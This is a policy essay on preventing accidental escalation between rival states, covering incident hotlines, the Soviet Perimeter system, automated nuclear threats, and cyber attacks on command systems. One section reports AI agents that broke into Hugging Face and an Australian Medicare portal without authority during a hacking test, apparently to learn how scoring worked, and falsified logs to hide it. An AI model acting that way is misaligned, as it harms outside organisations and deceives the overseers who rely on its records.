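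Prompt reporting also makes silence more alarming. If B always reports its accidents, A may reasonably conclude that an unexplained strike is an attack, when B's officers are still trying to find out what happened or the communication line is down. B should therefore send its first message before the inquiry has any results, saying only that the government did not order the strike and is investigating.

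India and Pakistan had agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests and in 2007 to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covered this launch, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and India's version is generally considered conventional. In *Unguided missile*, the Indian politician Tewari (2022) responded to the launch by calling for a nuclear dialogue between the two countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions a possible Autonomous Incidents Agreement for AI, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would serve a similar purpose.

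### False claims of malfunction

A state could also attack deliberately and blame a malfunction. Autonomous weapons would make the lie easier, because no officer has to take the blame and outsiders can rarely check the software. The more often attackers would claim a malfunction, the less such a claim is worth. In the example with ten attacks for each accident, suppose that B reports every accident but also calls half of its attacks accidents. A strike that B calls an accident still has an 83 percent chance of being an attack. If B lied about only one attack in 50, the chance would be about 17 percent.

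Falsely claiming that a launch was an accident is of limited use to a state that wants to frighten its rival into a concession, because the rival has to know that the attack was deliberate. The claim is more useful to a state that wants to test its rival's defenses. The 2022 launch gave India information about Pakistan's defenses, whether or not anyone intended it. Pakistan announced where its radar had picked up the missile and explained that it does not shoot at such objects in peacetime.

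A false claim of malfunction also becomes less believable each time a state makes it and as the state's weapons become safer. A government that has helped its rival install good safeguards has reason to doubt the rival's next claim of a malfunction. That doubt is a benefit of helping if the rival is lying, but it makes an honest explanation harder to accept.

An honest government can support its account by doing things that an attacker would avoid. It can try to destroy the weapon in flight, as the 1971 agreement requires, though India apparently had no means of doing so. It can also ground all weapons of the same type until it finds the fault, which would hinder a state planning a second strike. India could also have shown that the launch was accidental by accepting Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, but it relied on its own inquiry.

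## AI agents that acted without authority in 2026 and the US-China incident channel

In the summer of 2026, software agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers without authority. In the better-documented case, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. India had earlier taken two days to admit that it had fired a missile into Pakistan, even though its air force had a launch crew to question. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is a smaller step than helping a rival control its AI, because a warning comes after something has gone wrong.

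### Two break-ins by civilian agents

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had probably carried it out, or move to contain them, until July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

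METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A state can use logs to explain an accident to a rival only if the system that caused the accident cannot rewrite them.

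The other break-in came earlier, in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia announced this only after the attack on Hugging Face became public, so at least two weeks passed between the break-in and the announcement. Australian officials may have known before then.

In both cases the harm reached an organization outside OpenAI. The Hugging Face dates show that a victim can notice an attack before the developer knows its agents are involved. Until the developer finds out, the victim has no reliable way to learn whether anyone ordered the attack. Neither incident involved a weapon or a rival state, and neither led to retaliation. But a defense ministry that found the same agents in its networks during a crisis might not wait a week for an explanation, as a hacked company can.

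A mistake in the spring of 2026 apparently came closer to causing a military confrontation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

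CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case. If the account is right, the chatbot gave bad advice and people began to act on it, but no AI system disobeyed anyone. In this case, China would have gained from better American control of AI.

### What the two governments agreed in September

On September 20, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Huxiu points out that CNN had published its story about the cargo ship two days before the meeting, though neither government has linked the story to the talks.

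President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China described the same two steps as a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents," according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments said the next exchange would be in or by November.

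"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording," as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. An official could mistakenly take "super intelligence incident" to mean only a failure of the most advanced models. The agreement would then not cover a cheap drone that misidentified a truck, even though that error could kill soldiers on a border.

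Neither announcement defines an incident, whereas the 1971 US-Soviet agreement listed the events that each side had to report. Huxiu reported that the two governments still disagreed about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The channel needs some threshold, because reporting every case of AI going out of control would make it hard to notice the few that could start a conflict. A British institute cited by Huxiu counted 306 such cases in July 2026, or about ten a day.

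Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the governments to report any AI agent that gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents if the agent had come from one country and the systems it accessed had been in the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected them to report only incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold would give earlier warning, but it would oblige each government to tell its rival about many embarrassing failures at its own companies.

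Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about something that OpenAI has not told it, or does not yet know. The total delay before a rival hears of an incident is

delay = time to detect + time to identify the source + time to tell the government + time to tell the rival

An incident channel shortens only the last of these steps, in which the government notifies its rival. Suppose detection takes three days and identifying the source takes another four, roughly as at Hugging Face, and the company then takes a day to inform its government. If the channel cuts the final step from two days to an hour, the rival still waits about eight days instead of ten.

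Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the September steps to be confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not slow either country's development of AI or change the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. They are meant to make each side less opaque to the other, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She finds some basis for this in fears both governments share, especially about AI in nuclear weapons decisions. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. But China also sees AI as a danger to Communist Party rule, so it may want to discuss risks that the United States does not regard as risks.

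Her classification seems right, and it sets a fair standard. By that standard, a voluntary channel fails if nobody uses it, but not merely because the arms race continues unchanged. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

### Human authority and a military hotline

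Shortly before the summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had proposed going further. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. They published their recommendations together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, one from an American perspective and the other from a Chinese one.

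Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that the country under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

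Jiang proposed that neither country let AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and that both protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The first proposal would build on a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Rules like these would stop a government from deliberately handing such decisions to a machine. They would protect less against loss of control unless technical barriers also kept the agent away from the forbidden targets. A rival would also have trouble checking compliance, because it could detect an attack on its command system but not whether a person or a program had decided to launch it.

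Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries could not use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. One army might take it to mean that a person approves every target, while another might require only that a person switched the weapon on. The drone in the border example was under human control in the second sense when it killed six soldiers.

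Bessent's two accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, show why a definition would help. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version would let a machine choose targets in a minor operation, or in a major one that a person had already launched.

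VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

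Even a clear rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the mistake over the cargo ship, because people were involved at every stage. The boarding was apparently called off because someone had the experience to doubt the machine and the authority to stop the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warned that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

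Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, because he worried about automated exchanges in cyberspace. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating. Given how long OpenAI took to identify its own agents, a government could often honestly say only that it was still investigating in the first hours.

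### Calls that nobody answered

The two militaries already have a crisis hotline, but it has failed when the United States needed it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, blames the structure of the Chinese government. She wrote in January 2026 that no one in the government wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer." Junior officers who answer the phone have no authority to discuss anything substantive.

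If she is right, a new telephone line would not help much. A military AI incident that needs an answer within an hour would go through the same hierarchy as the balloon incident did. Chinese leaders could remedy this by authorizing in advance a brief first message that a duty officer could send without waiting for a political decision.

In 2023, during a public quarrel over a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the United States that it had little to gain from answering. That one refusal does not prove that China would ignore a call about a runaway cyber agent. A government that feared retaliation for an accident would have more reason to answer, or to call first. India had that reason in 2022 but reportedly did not use its hotline to Pakistan.

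Military contacts between the United States and China increased in 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and naval officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss the safety of encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such meetings at least let the people who would handle a crisis get to know one another. The two militaries were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress and differing views within the American administration.

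### Warning a rival and helping it

In the formula for net gain, helping a rival lowers p, the yearly chance of an uncontrolled event. A warning leaves p unchanged. It can only lower L, the loss that the event causes to state A, and only part of that loss. Let D be the direct damage to A, r the chance that A mistakes the event for an attack and goes to war over it, and W the cost of that war to A. Then

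L = D + r × W

In the original example, L was $10 billion. Suppose that $4 billion of this is direct damage and the rest comes from a 3 percent chance of a war costing $200 billion (the numbers are again invented). With a 2 percent yearly chance of an event, A's expected loss is $200 million a year, $80 million from direct damage and $120 million from the risk of war. If a warning always arrives and halves the chance of a mistaken war, it saves $60 million a year. That is slightly more than the $50 million that A's help saved in the original example, before costs.

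A warning can be worth as much as modest help when most of the danger comes from escalation. But it reduces the direct damage only if it reaches the victims while they can still protect themselves. For example, a warning does not help a hospital's patients if a cyber agent has already shut the hospital down.

The warning also has to get through. The developer or the armed forces must recognize the system as theirs, their government must decide to send the warning, someone in the rival capital must answer, and the leaders there must believe it. If each step has a 70 percent chance of happening in time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only about 24 percent, and the saving falls from $60 million to about $14 million. A technical barrier that keeps an agent out of foreign networks does not depend on any of these steps.

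Governments still have good reasons to begin with warnings. Warnings take little effort and need not reveal how a weapon works, although Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A warning also does not make the rival's weapons more effective, and a government can issue one even when nobody has a reliable safety method to share, which is often the case with AI.

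The two governments have talked about doing more to prevent incidents. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help each side find dangerous behavior before a model reaches the public or the armed forces. In a November 24 article in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

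It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 and were preparing for it through their trade talks. No account of the meeting or its results seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may have postponed it or held it without announcing anything.

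Competition limits what the two governments could share at such a meeting. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that thinks this way can warn its rival about accidents without contradicting itself, but it will scrutinize any testing method that might also help the rival build better models.

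Better testing before release would also not address the danger seen at Hugging Face, where the agents attacked during a test. To prevent a similar attack in China, American specialists would have to explain how to run dangerous tests safely, as well as what to test for.

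## Automatic retaliation and deliberate unpredictability

The case for helping a rival control its weapons depends on the rival wanting to control them. It usually does, but a state can sometimes gain by giving up control, or seeming to, because its opponent may then back down from a dispute that neither government would deliberately start a war over.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

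A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also ruin the state that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggested threatening a risk of war instead. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the other will probably not believe the threat. But if the first starts rocking the boat, both may drown even though neither wants to, so the other has a reason to row.

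He also imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a known probability of setting off a total war. The box keeps running until the opponent meets its owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it.

An example with invented numbers shows why that last condition matters. State A's troops have occupied an island that state B also claims. Each state values the island at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a war. A can ignore a threat by B to declare war, because B would lose 1,000 over something worth 10. B then starts a mechanism that has a 0.5 percent chance each week of causing a war and stops only when A's troops leave. Each week they stay, A's expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000, or 5, so after two weeks it equals the value of the island. Waiting will not stop the mechanism, so A does best to leave at once.

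B runs the same risk. If A leaves within a week, B has accepted an expected loss of 5 for an island worth 10. But if B could switch the mechanism off, A might stay, hoping that B would lose its nerve first. The risk also has to be small, because at 2 percent a week, B's expected loss in the first week alone would be 20, twice the value of the island.

Strategists call this tying one's own hands. They usually illustrate it with a game of chicken in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other can swerve.

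The box was a thought experiment, but Schelling believed that limited wars had a similar effect, because neither side could be sure of keeping them limited. He also saw an advantage in threatening a risk of war rather than certain war. If the threat failed, a government that had threatened certain war would have to fight or lose credibility, while one that had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war could carry out its threat and probably still avoid war.

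Some officials worked on both control and coercion. John McNaughton described nuclear locks in his 1962 speech and later drew on Schelling's ideas when the Johnson administration tried to coerce North Vietnam through gradual bombing, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*.

### How automatic Perimeter was

The best-known real system for automatic retaliation is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them or cut their communications before they could order a response. Perimeter's well-protected command missiles would take off and broadcast launch orders to the rest of the missile force.

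On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as an exercise of the secret system, which he traced to the 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the system entered service in 1985, when the Soviet government believed that President Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war.

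Sources disagree about how much Perimeter could do on its own. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described a system that left the last decision to a person. His sources included Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. In this account, Perimeter stayed mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis, and then worked as follows:

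1. It monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
2. If it found them, it checked whether the communication links to the General Staff still worked.
3. If the links were dead, it gave the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

The journalist David Hoffman gave a similar account in an interview on Daily Kos (2009). He described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. He said Soviet planners had also drawn up a version without the officers but dropped it because even they found it too risky.

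One of the designers supports Hoffman's account. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected interviews with former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles for more than 30 years, said he and his staff had designed a trigger that would use sensors to launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on a trusted general's advice, and it "was never realized." The record of Surikov's interview comes from the interviewer's notes, not a tape. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, adds that the interviews reveal doubts about the system's reliability.

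Most of these accounts are consistent if the Soviet Union had the command missiles but not a fully automatic trigger. The name "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion because Hoffman uses it only for the abandoned plan, while others use it for the whole system. The Soviet Union probably deployed a system that could give junior officers the authority to launch but could not launch without them.

### A reason to wait

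Perimeter could look dangerous to everyone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation emphasized that the system would bypass every layer of command and give one officer in a bunker the power to retaliate. Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion but not who had caused it. If an accident or a third country's weapon had destroyed Moscow during a crisis with the United States, the officer would have seen much the same evidence as after an American attack, and he would have had no superior to ask.

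Thompson's Soviet sources believed that Perimeter made war less likely, and said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch too early. Leaders who know that their forces will retaliate anyway are under less pressure to launch on a warning that may be false, just as they are when their missiles can survive an attack. Blair agreed in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that Perimeter made a launch on false warning less likely by relieving this pressure.

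A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let q be the chance that the warning is real, W the loss from starting a war by mistake, R the loss the leaders see in failing to retaliate, and g the chance that the backup system retaliates if they are killed. Launching at once looks better than waiting only if

q > W / (W + (1 − g) × R)

If W and R are equal and there is no backup, leaders launch once they think the warning is more likely real than false. If they have a backup that they trust to work nine times in ten, they wait until they are about 91 percent sure that the warning is real.

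The calming effect therefore depends on trust in the backup, and Surikov's testimony suggests that Soviet leaders had little. He told Hines that the Soviet Union planned to strike first in a crisis because knowledgeable leaders did not believe that their communications, launchers and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. He did not say whether Perimeter changed their minds.

Even so, a system that waits for explosions is safer than one that reacts to a warning. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction because it showed suspiciously few missiles and radar had detected none. Perimeter was not yet in service, but the system Thompson describes would not have reacted to that alarm, because nothing had exploded on Soviet soil. An automatic system that launched on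 satellite warning would have lacked that requirement for an explosion.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A doomsday machine deters only an enemy who knows about it, a point familiar from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Thompson explained in an interview with KPBS (2009) that the United States kept aircraft in the air around the clock as a backup for retaliation and told the Soviets about them to deter an attack. The Soviet government told the Americans nothing about Perimeter.

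The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes his explanation. Soviet officials kept the system secret partly out of habit and partly because they feared the United States would find a way to disable it. But they had also built it to deter themselves, and if it existed mainly to restrain Soviet leaders, only those leaders needed to know about it.

The secrecy was still dangerous, because an American president might have attacked Moscow's leaders in the mistaken belief that this would prevent retaliation, and both countries would have suffered. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and did not use it to frighten anyone, the system is also poor evidence that states benefit from seeming uncontrollable. In 2009 Thompson believed that the system still existed but was not on hair-trigger alert.

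### British experiments on automated threats

There is no record of a government using an automatic launch system to win a dispute, so the evidence comes from surveys. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contains the final version of the British research that appeared earlier in *Out of the Loop Again*.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin controlled the launch, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

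| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for a NATO attack | Perceived risk of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear change (about 39 percent in both versions) | Down about 9 points | No clear change |

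In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed a NATO attack under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the ordinary one. The second survey omitted a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. This omission probably weakened the contrast between the two versions.

The politicians became less willing to fight even though they did not think Russian nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not reason or bargain with the decision maker. They may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Unlike the public, each politician read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

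These experiments are good evidence that automation changes first reactions to a threat, but weaker evidence of how leaders would react in a crisis, when they would have intelligence briefings, allies and time to reconsider, and their decisions could kill people. The researchers also told participants that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this, since it would be unlikely to show an enemy the source code, and that it would have a reason to bluff. They argue that even a doubtful claim could have some effect, but they call the measured changes modest, and most participants did not change their views.

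### Weapons that attack those who comply

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make conventional threats more credible, though they have not tested this. A state could surround a disputed reef with armed sea drones and announce that its officers could not call them off. A foreign captain could no longer hope that an officer would hesitate to fire. If the drones were also unpredictable, the captain might fear them even more.

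Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it implies a promise not to destroy him if he complies. Drones that sometimes attack ships outside a forbidden zone break that promise. If c is the chance that the drones attack a ship that enters the zone, and a is the chance that they attack one that stays out, a captain's reason to stay out depends on c − a.

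Suppose reliable drones would attack 40 percent of the ships that enter a forbidden zone and 1 percent of those that stay out, while erratic drones would attack 50 percent and 30 percent. Staying out then lowers a ship's risk by 39 percentage points if the drones are reliable, but by only 20 if they are erratic. The erratic drones are more dangerous, but they give a captain less reason to obey and the captain's government more reason to destroy them first.

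The British results show the same problem. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use about as much if NATO held back as if it attacked. On these averages, backing down reduced the perceived risk no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident could make the target give in. Giving in for that reason makes sense only if it would quickly end the danger, for instance because Russia would switch the system off.

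A threat can be automatic without being erratic. Schelling's box worked because the opponent knew the odds and could end the risk by complying. Drones that worked this way would need to identify ships accurately and stop attacking as soon as the ships withdrew. Their owner might refuse a radio link that let officers recall them, but would still want help preventing misidentification.

Conventional drones also make a weaker threat than nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz judge that automating drones is much less risky than automating nuclear launch because drones are less destructive. For the same reason, a rival may accept the loss of a few ships unless it fears that the fighting will spread.

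### Refusing help or hiding it

A state that benefits from seeming uncontrollable has a reason to turn down help that would visibly restore its control. Suppose, hypothetically, that a recall system would reduce state B's expected accident losses by $30 million a year, but B believes its dangerous reputation wins it concessions worth $50 million a year. If installing the system openly would end that reputation, B would refuse it even if it were free. If B could install it secretly, it would get both the savings and the concessions.

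State A would then be safer than it knew. It would benefit from the lower risk of accidents, but might continue making concessions to avoid a danger that had mostly passed, or keep its forces on higher alert than necessary. B could create a similar situation without help by announcing an automatic system while keeping people in charge.

A safeguard is harder for B to keep secret when A supplies it, because A knows what it delivered, though perhaps not whether B installed it. B would therefore rather learn from published research than accept equipment or joint training. B might also accept A's help but hide it from a third state that it wanted to intimidate.

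This weakens the argument's fourth premise, because B may refuse the measures that A offers. But the conflict arises mainly over the means to stop or recall a weapon and over rules that require a human decision. Protection against theft barely weakens a threat of automatic retaliation, and preventing drones from crashing at home does not make them less of a deterrent.

It also probably applies to few governments. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear launch because they dislike giving up personal control. Governments are probably most tempted to automate it if they fear a strike on their leaders, are losing a conventional war or distrust their own officers. Soviet leaders feared such a strike, yet Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger.

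### The 2024 statement on human control

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In effect, each publicly gave up the option of threatening the other with an automatic launch. They probably gave up little, since neither government had shown any wish to make such a threat. But a leader who made one later would contradict the statement, and a bluff would be harder to believe.

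The presidents did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. As Thompson describes it, Perimeter might have met their standard, because an officer in the bunker made the final decision. Keeping humans in the loop is not enough by itself, as Michael Depp and Paul Scharre warned in War on the Rocks and the mistake over the Chinese cargo ship later showed.

The statement was still not binding in August 2026, when Schwartz and Horowitz described it as informal. They proposed a treaty that would include more nuclear states and require each to write the ban into its own law, though they conceded that compliance might be impossible to verify. Trump and Xi apparently discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen that November, but nothing in writing followed. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia, which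 inherited Perimeter, has not.

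## Attacks on a rival's command systems

A government that wants its rival's missiles never to fire by mistake may also want them to fail in a war. These aims conflict because the codes, radars and communications that let a rival's leaders restrain their forces also let them order an attack. A state preparing for war therefore has reason to disable these systems, even though it would like its rival to improve them in peacetime.

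A nuclear command system consists of the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the centers where leaders decide how to respond, the crews who would launch the weapons, and the communications between them. Disabling part of this system could keep many missiles in their silos at once, and the system may be easier to damage than the missiles. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, cite a 1979 American task group that described its own country's warning and communications systems as "fragile."

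### Canopy Wing

In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called Canopy Wing to interfere with Soviet command and control. An East German officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay write that the documents described cutting Soviet commanders off from their forces just before an attack, so that the commanders could not order a counterattack. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) quotes Warsaw Pact officials as saying that the program "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines." Because these accounts come from the East German side, we can't be certain how far the program got or whether it would have worked.

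The United States would have been unlikely to use Canopy Wing to cut Soviet communications without also striking Soviet missiles. Soviet engineers would soon have restored communications, and their repairs would have made the American methods useless. Soviet leaders would then have expected an attack at any moment. Because the United States would have had only one chance to use these methods, it would have been under strong pressure to launch a full attack once it had cut communications.

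*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that the United States kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The Soviets may have done so for their long-range nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

Soviet leaders feared an attack on their command systems. The new missiles that the United States planned to put in Western Europe in late 1983 could reach Soviet command centers within minutes. In May 1981 the KGB announced Project RYaN, a secret effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack by NATO. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the project's catalogue of 292 warning signs, which included activity in the White House parking lot. According to a KGB officer who spied for Britain, agents abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. In August 1984 a senior KGB official told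 the East German spy chief that he worried faulty signs might deceive them. Jones believes both men feared that a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first.

Not everyone in the KGB took RYaN so seriously. The KGB's last chairman called the project "sort of window dressing." Yuri Andropov, who launched it, had said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one.

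Soviet fear of losing command had practical effects, including the Perimeter system. If missiles need a code from Moscow to fire, an enemy can stop them by cutting Moscow's communications. A government that expects this will be tempted to hand out codes early or let junior officers act alone. American plans to attack Soviet command therefore gave Moscow a reason to weaken the controls on nuclear use that American officials had promoted in the 1960s.

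### Sabotage before launch

Cyber operations give states another way to make a rival's weapons fail. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. Lindsay attributes it to the United States and Israel. The malware took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software companies fixed the security flaws it used within weeks of its discovery in 2010. Stuxnet attacked an enrichment plant, which is probably much easier to reach than the command system of a working nuclear force.

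In March 2017 the New York Times reported that the United States had used cyber and electronic means against North Korea's missile program. Planners call such operations "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline. The American government has reason not to confirm them. Outsiders cannot tell how many of North Korea's failed tests, if any, resulted from sabotage, because new missiles often fail anyway.

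Sabotage that makes a missile fail on its launch pad hurts nobody abroad, but a missile that fails in flight may come down in a neighboring country. The saboteur would then have caused the kind of accident that safety aid is supposed to prevent.

Sabotage also makes a rival suspicious of help. Russian officers x-rayed the American computers for their warhead inventory, and Pakistani officials thought American locks might contain a hidden switch. These precautions were reasonable if the helper might also be a saboteur. The officials who offer help may not know about the sabotage. Green and Long report that very few people in the American government have a full picture of its secret military capabilities, and that players in classified war games often have to trust that such capabilities exist and will work. An American engineer could sincerely offer to repair a weakness in a rival's communications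 while another office was planning to exploit it.

### A secret advantage in a crisis

Secrecy creates a further danger, which Gartzke and Lindsay consider worse than panic. A state can show its nuclear missiles to an enemy without weakening them much, because the enemy still has almost no way to stop them. Showing them helps both sides judge what a war would cost. A state cannot reveal a planned cyberattack as safely, because an enemy who learns enough about it to believe the threat can usually repair the weakness it exploits.

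Suppose, using invented numbers, that state A would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war and 150 by backing down in a crisis. State B expects A to back down. But A has secretly disabled B's command system and believes there is a 90 percent chance that B cannot retaliate. A therefore estimates its expected loss from war at only 100 and prefers to fight. B stands firm because it does not know that its deterrent has failed. If B knew, it would probably give way, but A cannot tell B without losing the advantage.

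What happens depends on whether A has really broken in, whether B notices, and whether B can repair the damage in time. The likely results, according to Gartzke and Lindsay, are these:

| | B's command system is intact | A has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| B notices nothing | Deterrence holds | Both stand firm, with a high risk of war |
| B detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | B wrongly thinks it is weak, and may give way or launch in haste | B knows it is weak, and may give way or launch in haste |
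| B detects an intrusion and repairs it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

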